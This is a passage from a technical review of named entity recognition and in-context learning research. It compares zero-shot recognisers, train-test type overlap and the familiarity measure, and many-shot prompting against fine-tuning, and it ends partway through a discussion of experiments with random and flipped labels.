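Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023), in *GLiNER*, used the same ChatGPT labels to train a much smaller model that writes no text. Its input is a list of type names followed by a sentence. The network computes a vector q for each type name and a vector S for each run of up to 12 words, and scores every pair with

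σ(S · q), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A dot product of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a dot product of −1 gives 0.27. The system considers only pairs that score above 0.5, and where two spans overlap it normally keeps the one with the higher score. Any phrase can serve as a type name, because the network computes q from the words in the phrase.

In *GoLLIE*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) addressed the problem that datasets define the same entity type differently. For example, ACE05 counts pronouns as persons, but CoNLL-2003 does not. They fine-tuned Code Llama, a model for writing programs, mostly on human-labelled news and biomedical datasets. The prompt presents each type as Python code containing its definition from the annotation guidelines and a few sample names. During training, they sometimes replaced the type names with placeholders such as LABEL_1 so that the model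 had to rely on the definitions.

All three papers report results on CrossNER, which covers artificial intelligence, literature, music, politics and science, and on the two MIT sets of queries about films and restaurants.

| System | Weights | NER training data | Given for each type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniversalNER | 13 billion | Passages labelled by ChatGPT | Name | 56 |
| GoLLIE | 7 billion | Human-labelled datasets | Name, definition, sample names | 58 |
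| GLiNER | 0.3 billion | The same passages as UniversalNER | Name | 61 |

ChatGPT averaged 47.5, less than the two systems trained on its labels. On film queries it scored 5.3, while UniversalNER scored 48.7. Those systems probably did not learn a skill from ChatGPT's labels that ChatGPT lacked, so its low score reflects the prompt more than its ability, and beating it is a weak test.

None of these three systems had trained on labelled examples from the seven test sets, so the datasets were new to them. They would not meet the stricter definition in *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (2025), under which no annotated data is available at all, only unlabelled text.

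GoLLIE does not quite meet even the looser definition. Where a dataset had no public guidelines, experts wrote some after studying its labelled development examples, and some of the sample names came from the dataset's training set. Removing the sample names lowered GoLLIE's average over all its zero-shot tests from 55.3 to 49.9. Under Perez and colleagues' rule for true few-shot learning, the labels behind those guidelines and names would count as labelled examples used for the task.

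### Test types that were in the training data

In *FAMILIARITY*, Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024) measured how new the entity types in the tests were. They trained GLiNER's architecture on five automatically built datasets and tested each model on the same seven benchmarks. Since the architecture stayed the same, differences in scores had to come mainly from the training data. GPT-3.5 labelled two of the datasets, NuNER and PileNER, while NERetrieve and LitSet took their labels from knowledge bases. The fifth, AskNews, adds news articles, and its model started from the one trained on NuNER.

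In some of these training datasets, including PileNER, which was used to train both UniversalNER and GLiNER, more than 80% of the test entity types appeared under exactly the same name. The models generally did better on types that appeared in their training data, and F1 for those types rose by 0.04 to 0.08 with each tenfold increase in mentions.

Counting identical names is a poor measure of overlap because it misses pairs such as "corporation" and "organisation". Deleting every exact match from the training data could still leave most of the examples of similar types in place. The count also gives the same weight to a type with one mention as to a type with 10,000. LitSet contains more than 80% of the test types, yet the model trained on it did badly.

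Golde and colleagues' alternative, called familiarity, takes both similarity and frequency into account. For a test type, it works as follows:

1. A language model turns the test type's name and every training type's name into vectors. The similarity s of two names is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with negative values set to 0.
2. Each training type's similarity goes into a list once for every mention of that type.
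3. The list is sorted from highest to lowest, and only the first K values remain. Golde and colleagues use K = 1,000.
4. Familiarity is the average of these values, with weight 1/k for the value in position k:

Familiarity = (s₁/1 + s₂/2 + … + s_K/K) / (1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

The score for a whole test is the average of the scores for its entity types. In an example with invented similarities, the test type is "organisation" and K is 4. The training data has two mentions of "corporation" (similarity 0.8), one of "team" (0.5) and three of "colour" (0.1).

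| Position | Training type | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | corporation | 0.8 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 2 | corporation | 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.400 |
| 3 | team | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| 4 | colour | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.025 |

The products add up to 1.392 and the weights to 2.083, so the familiarity is 0.67. An exact comparison of names would have found no overlap. With only one mention of "corporation", the familiarity would be 0.53.

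### What familiarity explains

These are the results for the five training datasets. The last column gives the correlation between familiarity and F1 across individual test types.

| Training data | Type names | Familiarity | F1 | Correlation per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 500 | 0.563 | 0.287 | 0.52 |
| LitSet | 242,900 | 0.695 | 0.380 | 0.34 |
| NuNER | 192,100 | 0.893 | 0.551 | 0.30 |
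| PileNER | 12,600 | 0.887 | 0.568 | 0.31 |
| AskNews | 12,600 | 0.899 | 0.585 | 0.46 |

Across the five datasets, F1 correlates closely with familiarity. But five points are very few, and they form two groups, with the two datasets derived from knowledge bases lower on both measures than the other three. The groups also differ in how thoroughly they mark entities. LitSet, derived from data for another task, averages 0.8 mentions per sentence, against 4.5 for NuNER. The correlations per type avoid this problem because each compares types within a single model, but they are only moderate. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in F1 between types that familiarity accounts for, which is between 9% and 27%.

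A second experiment gives better evidence that overlap matters. Golde and colleagues split NuNER and PileNER by how close each training entity type was to its nearest test type, and trained a separate model on each part.

| Training types kept | NuNER: familiarity | F1 | PileNER: familiarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the test types | 0.865 | 0.425 | 0.896 | 0.435 |
| Middle of the range | 0.637 | 0.309 | 0.551 | 0.262 |
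| Least similar | 0.364 | 0.237 | 0.389 | 0.298 |

The same annotator labelled every part of a dataset, so annotation quality is unlikely to explain the drop of 14 to 19 points from the first row to the last. The amount of data might explain some of the drop, since types such as "person" are close to the test types and very common. With PileNER, the least similar types worked slightly better than the middle ones, which familiarity does not explain.

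The last row is also the best evidence in this experiment for transfer to new types. Models trained only on the types least like those in the test still reached an F1 of 0.24 to 0.30, roughly half the score of models trained on the full datasets. Some of that performance may come from the encoder's pretraining, which familiarity does not measure.

The measure has other limits. It compares the names of entity types but not what annotators marked under them, so "artist" and "musician" are rated as similar even if two datasets use them differently. Its scale also depends on the model that produces the vectors. NERetrieve scores 0.563 with the recommended model but 0.823 with BERT, so scores from different papers are comparable only if both used the same model. With K at 1,000, the ten closest mentions get 39% of the weight and those after the thousandth get no weight, although they can still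 help.

### GoLLIE on seen and unseen labels

Sainz and colleagues sorted GoLLIE's test labels by whether they overlap with its training labels. They compared meanings as well as names, so they counted "country" as seen because the training data had "geopolitical entity". The scores are averages over NER and event-extraction datasets.

| Model | Seen labels | Unseen labels |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, no guidelines | 41.2 | 31.6 |
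| GoLLIE, 7 billion | 54.6 | 47.5 |
| GoLLIE, 13 billion | 54.2 | 48.0 |
| GoLLIE, 34 billion | 54.7 | 51.4 |

For the 7-billion-weight model, almost all of the gap between the columns comes from one dataset rather than from a general drop on new labels. On the entities in WikiEvents, GoLLIE scored 81.5 on seen labels and 0 on the four unseen ones, which include "abstract" and "side of conflict". On the ten other datasets with both kinds of label, it averaged 52.0 on seen labels and 52.1 on unseen ones, and it scored higher on the unseen labels in eight of the ten.

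One reason is that a label that counts as seen can mislead the model if its meaning has changed. In CrossNER's literature texts, for example, "person" means anyone who is not a writer, and "miscellaneous" means whatever the other labels don't cover. Training can also interfere with a new label. GoLLIE often labelled political parties as organisations, as in its training data, even when the prompt defined a separate type for them. Many "unseen" labels, such as "university" or "politician", are subdivisions of seen ones, so the model had already been trained to find such names and only had to classify them more finely.

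Comparing the first two rows is more informative because both models were trained on the same datasets. On unseen labels, guidelines raised F1 by 16 points. F1 rose from 4.2 to 65.1 for "writer" and from 0 to 76.4 for "trailer" in film queries. Overlap between training and test types cannot explain that difference. GoLLIE evidently used the information about each type in the prompt, though part of the gain came from the sample names.

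### Examples from another domain

Demonstrations can also show a recogniser what an entity type means. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Instruction Tuning for Open NER with Large Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 5,000 passages from UniversalNER's ChatGPT-labelled data, placing two similar labelled passages before each one. They then tested the model with no demonstrations and with two retrieved from the same data.

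The demonstrations lowered average F1 on the seven English benchmarks from 57.0 to 52.8. Scores fell on all seven, and by 10 points on film queries. On eight Chinese benchmarks, with a different model and training set, the average fell from 47.7 to 46.9. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT labels entities differently from the people who labelled the tests. If so, the model learned the wrong conventions from the demonstrations. When the researchers discarded retrieved passages that shared too few words with the test sentence, the demonstrations raised scores instead.

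Demonstrations from the test dataset's own training portion did help, although in English the model needed a large enough pool to choose from. GPT-NER also gained from such a pool. So demonstrations help partly by showing the model a particular dataset's labelling conventions, and a user with a new entity type and no labelled examples can't get that benefit by borrowing demonstrations from other datasets.

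### Is broad coverage a fair way to win?

Someone who wants to find diseases in medical notes has no reason to care whether "disease" was in the training data. A recogniser trained on thousands of entity types is more useful to them, and training it that way is legitimate. Golde and colleagues accept this and expect researchers to keep building their own training sets, but want them to report familiarity alongside F1.

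Golde, Haller and Akbik (2026) argue in *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* that coverage leads to real transfer, because a model trained on many overlapping and synonymous type names has to learn what the names mean and can then handle names it has never seen. That is plausible, but a high score on "person" and "location" does not test it. Such a score shows that the system will work on common types, but not how well it will work on the unusual types that some users need.

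A model can also achieve most of the score without broad coverage in its fine-tuning data. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their model on only 500 of the ChatGPT-labelled passages, without demonstrations, and it averaged 50.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 57.4 when they used 20,000. Much of the ability probably came from Llama 3's pretraining, and even 500 passages would contain many people, places and organisations.

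### Newer systems and stricter tests

Recent work controls for some kinds of overlap better than others. For CALON, Wang and colleagues removed training texts that closely resembled test sentences, but they did not remove entity types that also appeared in the tests. CALON averaged 67.8 on CrossNER, against 62.4 for GLiNER2, a successor to GLiNER. CALON scored only 30.6 on MeasEval, a test about measurements.

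Their comparison also shows how much a zero-shot score depends on the type descriptions. GoLLIE scored 24.2 on restaurant queries in their test and 43.4 in its own paper. The prompts may explain much of the difference, because Wang and colleagues gave GoLLIE a short description of each type, whereas the original prompts had fuller guidelines with sample names.

Golde, Haller and Akbik (2026) introduce OTTER, a small recogniser for more than 100 languages. They checked that its training text was not unusually close to one of the test sets, but did not make the same check for type names. OTTER scored 0.66 on a test with three types and 0.30 on DynamicNER, which has 155. The number of types may explain part of the lower score, because a long list of similar types is hard whether or not the types are new. When the researchers expanded one test's list from 15 types to as many as 1,000 by adding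 common type names from PileNER, including synonyms and finer-grained types, F1 fell although the correct answers had not changed.

GPT-5 scored even lower on DynamicNER, at 0.20, but this is weak evidence about GPT-5. The printed prompt instructs the model to give the most specific type possible and has no place for the test's type names, although the paper says the prompts included them. A model that followed those instructions could find the right name and still be marked wrong for giving it a more specific type than the test uses.

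*NER Retriever* (2025) comes closer to a test of new types. The system searches a collection for entities of a requested type. Its training and test data share no types or documents, and one of the tests has 100 fine-grained types. R-precision is the share of correct results among the system's top R, where R is the number of correct results in the collection. Even when the researchers supplied the exact position of every entity, R-precision was between 0.34 and 0.37 on three datasets. Some overlap between training and test types may remain, because different types can still be close in meaning.

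*SAM-NER* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes zero-shot NER as still brittle when the domain or the set of types changes. Its method first sorts entities into a few general categories, then into the types used in the test. It is designed to use the fact that most new types refine old ones. This is sensible engineering, but it makes it harder to say what would count as a new type.

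## Hundreds of examples in the prompt against fine-tuning

A zero-shot recogniser suits someone who has no labelled examples of the names they want to find. Someone with a few hundred examples can either fine-tune a model on them or, now that models accept long inputs, put them all in the prompt. Researchers have often compared the two methods, but many comparisons use a different model or a different number of labels for each.

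### The same examples for both methods

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, tried to beat GPT-3's few-shot results by fine-tuning on the same number of labelled examples as Brown and colleagues had put in GPT-3's prompt, between 20 and 70 for each dataset. Their method, T-Few, starts from the T0 model and keeps its weights fixed. It multiplies each number in a layer's output by its own factor, and training adjusts only these factors. T-Few therefore trains up to 10,000 times fewer numbers than full fine-tuning.

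T-Few outperformed in-context learning, even by models 16 times its size. It also needed less compute to run, since a prompt with k demonstrations multiplies the compute for each answer by about k + 1. But the comparison matched only the number of examples. T0 had already been fine-tuned on many labelled tasks, and GPT-3 had not. Liu and colleagues also used nine of the test datasets to develop T-Few. T-Few was the first system to outperform humans on RAFT, which is a cleaner result because this collection of practical tasks has no validation set.

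Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared examples in the prompt with fine-tuning, using the same model and the same examples for both. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on 23 difficult tasks, many of them reasoning puzzles. They chose the training settings without a separate validation set, following Perez and colleagues' rule for true few-shot learning. Instead, they went through the examples one at a time. The model predicted the answer to each new example, which counted towards the score for those settings, and then trained on it.

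| Gemma 2 | Prompting, 30 examples | Fine-tuning, 30 examples | Prompting, about 150 | Fine-tuning, about 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 37.2% | 27.3% | 37.6% | 50.7% |
| 9 billion | 57.1% | 52.8% | 56.6% | 69.7% |
| 27 billion | 64.6% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 72.6% |

With 30 examples, prompting beat fine-tuning at every model size. With about 150, fine-tuning led by 8 to 13 points because the extra examples had not improved prompting. The table slightly favours prompting because it reports the score for whichever number of demonstrations worked best. On eleven easier language tasks with at most 100 examples each, the two methods were almost level for the larger models.

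So the 2022 biomedical result fits a broader pattern. Small fine-tuned models beat GPT-3 when each had 100 examples, although the models compared were also very different.

### Up to 2,000 demonstrations

Bornschein and colleagues put at most 100 demonstrations in a prompt. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) used up to about 2,000 in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, mostly with 7-billion-weight models, including versions of Llama 2 adapted to accept up to 80,000 tokens. Five of their six datasets involve sorting short texts, such as questions to a bank, into 6 to 151 categories. For the Llama 2 version with the longest input limit, increasing the demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points.

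They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same data. With relatively few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to the network. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than a prompt could hold. On Clinic-150, the dataset with the most categories, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples. One likely reason is that a prompted model can read category names such as "meal suggestion", whereas the fine-tuned model chose among numbered outputs and had to learn most of what each one meant.

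Choosing demonstrations similar to the question mattered less as the number of demonstrations grew. On the banking questions, BM25 retrieval beat random selection by 51.5 points with one demonstration and by 4.9 with 1,500. A fixed random set also takes less compute, because the model can process it once and reuse the result for every question.

Bertsch and colleagues restricted the model so that each demonstration could draw only on others near it in the prompt, while the test question could still draw on all of them. Accuracy barely changed. They conclude that the model mainly picks out relevant examples rather than combining them all into a complex rule. If so, many-shot prompting resembles a nearest-neighbour search, and a retrieval baseline with the same examples is needed to show what the model adds. However, nearby demonstrations do affect one another. With 1,169 demonstrations on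 Clinic-150, grouping them by label cut accuracy by 25.7 points.

On the sixth dataset, the SAMSum chat summaries, scores rose until the prompt held at least 250 demonstrations. Retrieval sometimes did worse than random selection. Mistral's best BERTScore, for example, was 81.3 with retrieved demonstrations and 81.8 with random ones. Nobody rated the summaries, so the higher scores could reflect a closer match to the references' length and style, as they could in Aly and colleagues' tests on the same dataset.

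### Named entities with 500 demonstrations

For NER, the largest test of this kind is by Zhang and colleagues. They tried seven models on four datasets: film queries, restaurant queries, CoNLL-2003 news stories and WNUT 2017 social media posts. They compared prompting with up to 500 demonstrations, chosen at random or by BM25, against a BERT model fine-tuned on the full training set. Detailed results cover six of the seven models. Each cell gives F1 with 500 demonstrations, first for random selection and then for BM25.

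| Model | Films | Restaurants | News | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1 / 72.9 | 79.4 / 79.6 | 88.8 / 91.1 | 57.5 / 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2 / 73.2 | 79.0 / 79.9 | 88.2 / 91.0 | 58.0 / 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.1 / 71.4 | 80.0 / 80.1 | 90.5 / 91.1 | 55.3 / 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.5 / 70.3 | 74.8 / 75.5 | 89.7 / 90.9 | 52.1 / 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.7 / 65.7 | 72.8 / 74.0 | 80.9 / 81.4 | 35.6 / 34.9 |
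| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.8 / 64.1 | 69.5 / 71.7 | 79.6 / 80.8 | 33.2 / 34.8 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 61.2 | 78.8 | 87.9 | 50.3 |
| Best published result | 71.2 | 79.6 | 94.3 | 52.8 |

Demonstrations helped a lot. Without them, GPT-4o scored 59.3 on films, 58.1 on restaurants, 67.5 on news and 47.9 on social media. With 500 randomly chosen demonstrations, the four large models beat BERT in every domain, except for Llama on restaurants. The two small models beat BERT only on films.

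Zhang and colleagues also conclude that about 100 demonstrations are enough to match or beat a supervised model. With 100 randomly chosen demonstrations, GPT-4o was about 5 points ahead of BERT on films and social media, level on news and 6.5 points behind on restaurants. The claim holds better when the demonstrations are retrieved, but retrieval requires the whole labelled training set.

When BM25 selects the examples, both the prompted models and BERT can draw on every label in the training set. With random selection, the prompted models use only 500 labelled sentences, while BERT trained on 14,041 for news, more than 7,600 for each of the query datasets and, by the paper's count, 1,000 for social media. This disadvantage makes the prompted models' scores more impressive. A comparison with BERT fine-tuned on the same 500 sentences is missing.

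The BERT baseline is also weak, at least on news. Its F1 of 87.9 is well below the 91.7 that Zhan and colleagues list for a BERT tagger on the same dataset, which none of the prompted models reaches. Zhang and colleagues used one set of training settings for all four datasets, which may partly explain the baseline's low score.

The smaller differences may also be noise. Of the 19 recall scores reported for DeepSeek-V3 on news, 18 are exact multiples of 1/462, which suggests that the researchers scored it on a sample with 462 entities rather than all 5,648 in the test set. With a sample that size, a recall of 0.89 would have a 95% interval of about 2.9 points either way, so DeepSeek's 0.3-point lead over BERT when given random demonstrations could be due to chance.

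The models may also have seen the test data in training. ChatGPT could recite part of CoNLL-2003, and the other three datasets have been public since 2013 or 2017. But memorised answers would not easily explain the 21-point rise in GPT-4o's score on news between zero and 500 demonstrations, unless the demonstrations helped it recall them. The rise is therefore better evidence of learning from the prompt than the final score is.

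### One hundred labels per domain

Zhang and colleagues matched the amount of labelled data more closely across methods on CrossNER. Many-shot prompting, GLiNER and their own method each had 100 human-labelled sentences per domain, across five domains.

| Method | Human labels per domain | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without demonstrations | 0 | 62.18 |
| Prompting with 100 demonstrations | 100 | 79.44 |
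| GLiNER, fine-tuned | 100 | 77.16 |
| BERT, trained on text labelled by DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 84.80 |

The second and third rows come closest to an equal-data comparison. Prompting was ahead in all five domains, though by only 0.5 points on music. The models still differ in size and earlier training, and GLiNER had already been trained on NER with thousands of entity types. The result therefore shows which system is better for a user with 100 labels, but not which method learns more from them.

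The last row combines the two methods. DeepSeek-V3 received the 100 labelled sentences as demonstrations and labelled 2,000 more from Wikipedia. For the half it was least confident about, three further prompts removed false entities, added missing ones and corrected types. The researchers then trained BERT on the result.

BERT scored more than 5 points higher than prompting with 100 demonstrations. Part of this gain came from the corrections, since applying them directly to the prompted model's answers raised its score to 81.85. The other 3 points may come from BERT learning the regular patterns in the labels and ignoring isolated mistakes. Most of BERT's knowledge of the domains came through the larger model, so it did not learn from the 100 human labels alone.

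Zhang and colleagues consider CrossNER less likely to be contaminated because it has so few labelled sentences. Its small size is weak reassurance, since a small dataset can leak as easily as a large one, and CrossNER was published in 2021.

### Five or ten demonstrations

With only a few demonstrations, smaller models do far worse. Zhan and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 9 billion weights and found that five demonstrations left all of them far below their own fine-tuned scores, which averaged 93.6 on CoNLL-2003 with the best output format. Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025), in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, report exact figures for five models of 7 or 8 billion weights on the same dataset:

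| Model | No demonstrations | One | Five | Ten | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 24.5 | 48.4 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2 | 39.6 | 52.3 | 59.8 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 | 12.1 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9 | 11.2 | 19.7 | 24.3 | 93.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.2 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 54.6 | 93.3 |

The prompted models had at most ten labelled sentences and the fine-tuned ones had 14,041, so the table does not show which method uses labels better. The prompted scores also depend heavily on the set-up. With ten demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.3 here but 59.5 on the same dataset in Zhang and colleagues' test. Zhang and colleagues had the model copy the sentence with tags around the names, whereas Dukić and colleagues had it list names and types in a fixed pattern, then matched the list back to the sentence.

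Zhan and colleagues conclude from the gap that NER ability comes mainly from fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues also tested two of the same eight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Going from five to 500 random demonstrations raised the two models' scores on news from about 51 to about 80, with no change to the weights. A longer prompt could therefore supply much of what the models lacked with five demonstrations.

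To test whether the models recognise entities or had merely memorised their labels, Zhan and colleagues also repeated the five-shot test on CleanCoNLL, the corrected version of CoNLL-2003. Users have to build CleanCoNLL themselves from the original data and a set of scripts, so the finished version is unlikely to be in any training data. Five-shot scores were again far below fine-tuned ones. This is evidence against the models having memorised the whole test, but a model could have been trained on other NER data and still do badly with five demonstrations.

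A second test replaced the type names with letters, such as A for organisations and B for persons. Average F1 changed by at most 0.17 points, whether or not the instruction explained the letters. The introduction to this experiment mentions few-shot prompting, but the description implies that the models were fine-tuned, since without an explanation they had to learn each letter's meaning from the training examples. The result therefore shows that thousands of examples are enough to teach a model a new label for a familiar category. It doesn't show whether a prompted model can do the same. Nor does it rule out that the model relied on memory, because a model that has memorised Siemens as an organisation only has to learn that organisations are now called A.

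### What the annotators wanted

Some of what demonstrations teach is specific to the dataset. Under the CoNLL-2003 rules, adjectives formed from names count as miscellaneous, so "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" should be labelled miscellaneous. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B labelled it a location. That is sensible, since the Permian Basin is a place, but it breaks a rule that nobody could work out from the word "location". A demonstration that labels "French" as miscellaneous would give the model a hint.

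Zhang and colleagues noticed the same problem with prompted models. In literature and science, the models often had difficulty determining where a name should end, for example whether a book title includes a long modifier. Adding demonstrations helped more than rewording the instruction. Labelling conventions may also explain why 100 demonstrations raised the CrossNER music score from 49.0 to 83.7, since the model's training had surely covered bands and albums already. Learning how one group of annotators labelled the text is still learning from the prompt, but it is little evidence of whether the model could learn an unfamiliar task.

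How much these conventions matter depends on the scoring. Zhan and colleagues sorted the CoNLL-2003 errors of their fine-tuned Llama and of BERT-MRC, an older fine-tuned system. The last row is calculated from the other three.

| Type of error | BERT-MRC | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a name | 45.5% | 13.7% |
| Marked something that is not a name | 11.1% | 25.2% |
| Right words, wrong type | 29.0% | 38.2% |
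| Wrong boundary | 14.4% | 22.9% |

Under strict matching, BERT-MRC has an F1 of 93.0 and Llama has 93.9. A lenient rule that accepts any overlapping span, whatever its entity type, would remove 61% of Llama's errors but only 43% of BERT-MRC's, so Llama's lead would grow. Prompted models would probably gain even more, since they have seen fewer examples of the conventions. The lenient rule makes sense for someone who wants to find every company in a document, but not for someone who has to add to an existing database with fixed rules.

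The requested output format can distort strict scores even more. When Zhan and colleagues had the fine-tuned models give the exact character position of each name, average F1 on CoNLL-2003 was 61.6. It rose to 92.4 when they checked only the words and types, because the models had found the names but could not count characters.

### When more demonstrations stop helping

Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, show how much the benefit varies by task. These are scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

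| Task | None | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information (FDA) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Extracting information (SWDE) | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Harder science questions (GPQA) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

On ARC-Challenge, four demonstrations raised accuracy by 55 points and the next 28 added nothing. A model cannot learn that much science from four questions, so the gain must have come from seeing how to answer. Information extraction kept improving for longer, perhaps because each new example could show another pattern or convention.

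Adding examples to the prompt can also lower a model's score. In *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B scored 78.0% with 256 examples on a test of whether a sentence answers a question, 76.8% with 512 and 66.7% with 1,024. Dikaios and colleagues found that a few representative examples often worked as well as larger sets for small models judging inferences.

Retrieving similar demonstrations does not always prevent accuracy from falling as more are added. Upasani and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the banking questions most similar to the test question from each of 77 categories. Accuracy fell from 83.4% with one question per category to 67.4% with 70 per category, or about 5,400 demonstrations in all. Random selection across the whole dataset worked better with long prompts.

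*Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024) examined classification with very many labels and found that longer prompts did not consistently help on some tasks. Bertsch and colleagues reply that length alone was not the cause, because on two of these tasks performance was either close to zero at every prompt length or already falling as demonstrations increased from one to ten. Both studies also tested the banking questions and found that more demonstrations helped there.

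Results differ again on reasoning tasks. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations with worked solutions in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. Adding more demonstrations gave unstable and often worse results for ordinary models, even one with 70 billion weights, but generally helped models trained to reason before answering. Qwen3 14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% to 73.1% when the number of demonstrations increased from 16 to 128, and the model wrote 24% less reasoning.

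Choosing demonstrations with similar questions worked on the banking dataset but not on mathematics, because problems that look alike can need different methods. The order of the demonstrations also mattered more as their number grew, the opposite of what Bertsch and colleagues saw in classification. These results are hard to explain if the model is just searching for the nearest example. They suggest that a reasoning model can take a method from a worked solution, although geometry was still a familiar subject.

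### Combining prompting with fine-tuning

The two methods can also be combined. Bornschein and colleagues fine-tuned models on prompts that contained demonstrations, as in MetaICL, but they trained and tested on the same task. They included demonstrations again at test time. With about 150 examples, the 27-billion-weight model reached 81.8% this way, against 72.6% with fine-tuning alone and 64.2% with prompting alone. The 2-billion-weight model reached 67.5% with the combined method, which is higher than the 27-billion-weight model's score with prompting alone.

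The gain nearly disappears when labelled data is plentiful. In Dukić and colleagues' tests with the full CoNLL-2003 training set, adding ten demonstrations to both training and testing raised Gemma's best score only from 93.2 to 93.8. They also tested semantic role labelling, which marks who did what to whom, with 27 classes. The same change lowered Llama 2's score on that task from 81.7 to between 55.6 and 69.6, depending on the training method. The researchers attribute this drop to the long prompts.

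One reason to combine the methods is that models use information differently depending on whether it came from the prompt or from fine-tuning. Bornschein and colleagues cite Berglund and colleagues (2023), who found that a model fine-tuned on the fact that A is B often fails to infer that B is A, but usually succeeds when the fact is in the prompt. The two methods could therefore score equally on a standard test and still differ in what they allow a model to do with the same information.

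Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs between January and May 2025, and Bertsch and colleagues' strongest models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models kept improving on Clinic-150 with more examples than the usual few-shot range, but they levelled off quickly, and part of the improvement came from producing fewer invalid labels. In the newer biomedical tests, fine-tuned PubMedBERT still outperformed prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro on the NCBI disease names.

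## Random, flipped and renamed labels: is the task learned or recognised?

Brown and colleagues left open whether demonstrations teach a model a new task or only help it recognise a familiar one. Researchers have since tried to distinguish the two possibilities by changing the labels in the demonstrations, often to wrong ones.

### One prompt with four sets of labels

For example, a prompt might contain four labelled film reviews, followed by a fifth, "A warm and clever film", for the model to label. Only the four labels change between versions of the prompt.

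| Review | Correct | Random | Flipped | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I laughed from start to finish | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| The plot never gets going | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| Superb acting throughout | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| Two hours I will never get back | negative | negative | positive | bar |

When the labels are correct, it is hard to tell whether a model answers "positive" because it learned the task from the example pairs or because it had already learned the word's meaning in pretraining.

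Random labels contain no information about the rule. If a model answers as accurately with them as with correct labels, it must be relying on what it already knew, while a fall in accuracy means it was using the input-label pairs.

With flipped labels, the example pairs contradict the meanings of the label words. Given a positive input, a model that follows the pairs answers "negative", and one that follows the meanings answers "positive". Researchers often score the answers against the true labels. Accuracy well below 50% on a two-class task then means that the model has adopted the flipped rule. Accuracy near 50% is ambiguous, because a model that guesses at random would score the same.

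When arbitrary symbols replace the labels, only the example pairs show that "foo" goes with praise. A model that succeeds has used those pairs, although it may have learned only a new name for a familiar category.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, report results for 12 models, counting each of six models twice because they used it in two ways. In the "direct" method, the model estimates the probability of each label after the input. In the "channel" method, it estimates the probability of the input after each label, and the prediction is the label that makes the input most probable. The models ranged from a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to GPT-3. The researchers used 16 demonstrations and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets.

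For nearly all models, random labels lowered scores by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. MetaICL, which had trained on prompts with demonstrations, lost less than a point. Other changes to the demonstrations usually did more harm:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences in place of the task's inputs | A loss of 3 to 16 points in most settings |
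| Random English words in place of the labels | A loss of 5 to 16 points with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Overall no better than having no demonstrations |

The demonstrations therefore helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them. However, wrong labels could barely lower some models' scores, because with the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and a model with 6.7 billion parameters did no better than guessing on many of the datasets even when the labels were correct.

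Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averaging over datasets had hidden large differences. They used 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and measured accuracy instead of macro F1. For each dataset, they varied the percentage s of correct labels and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × s

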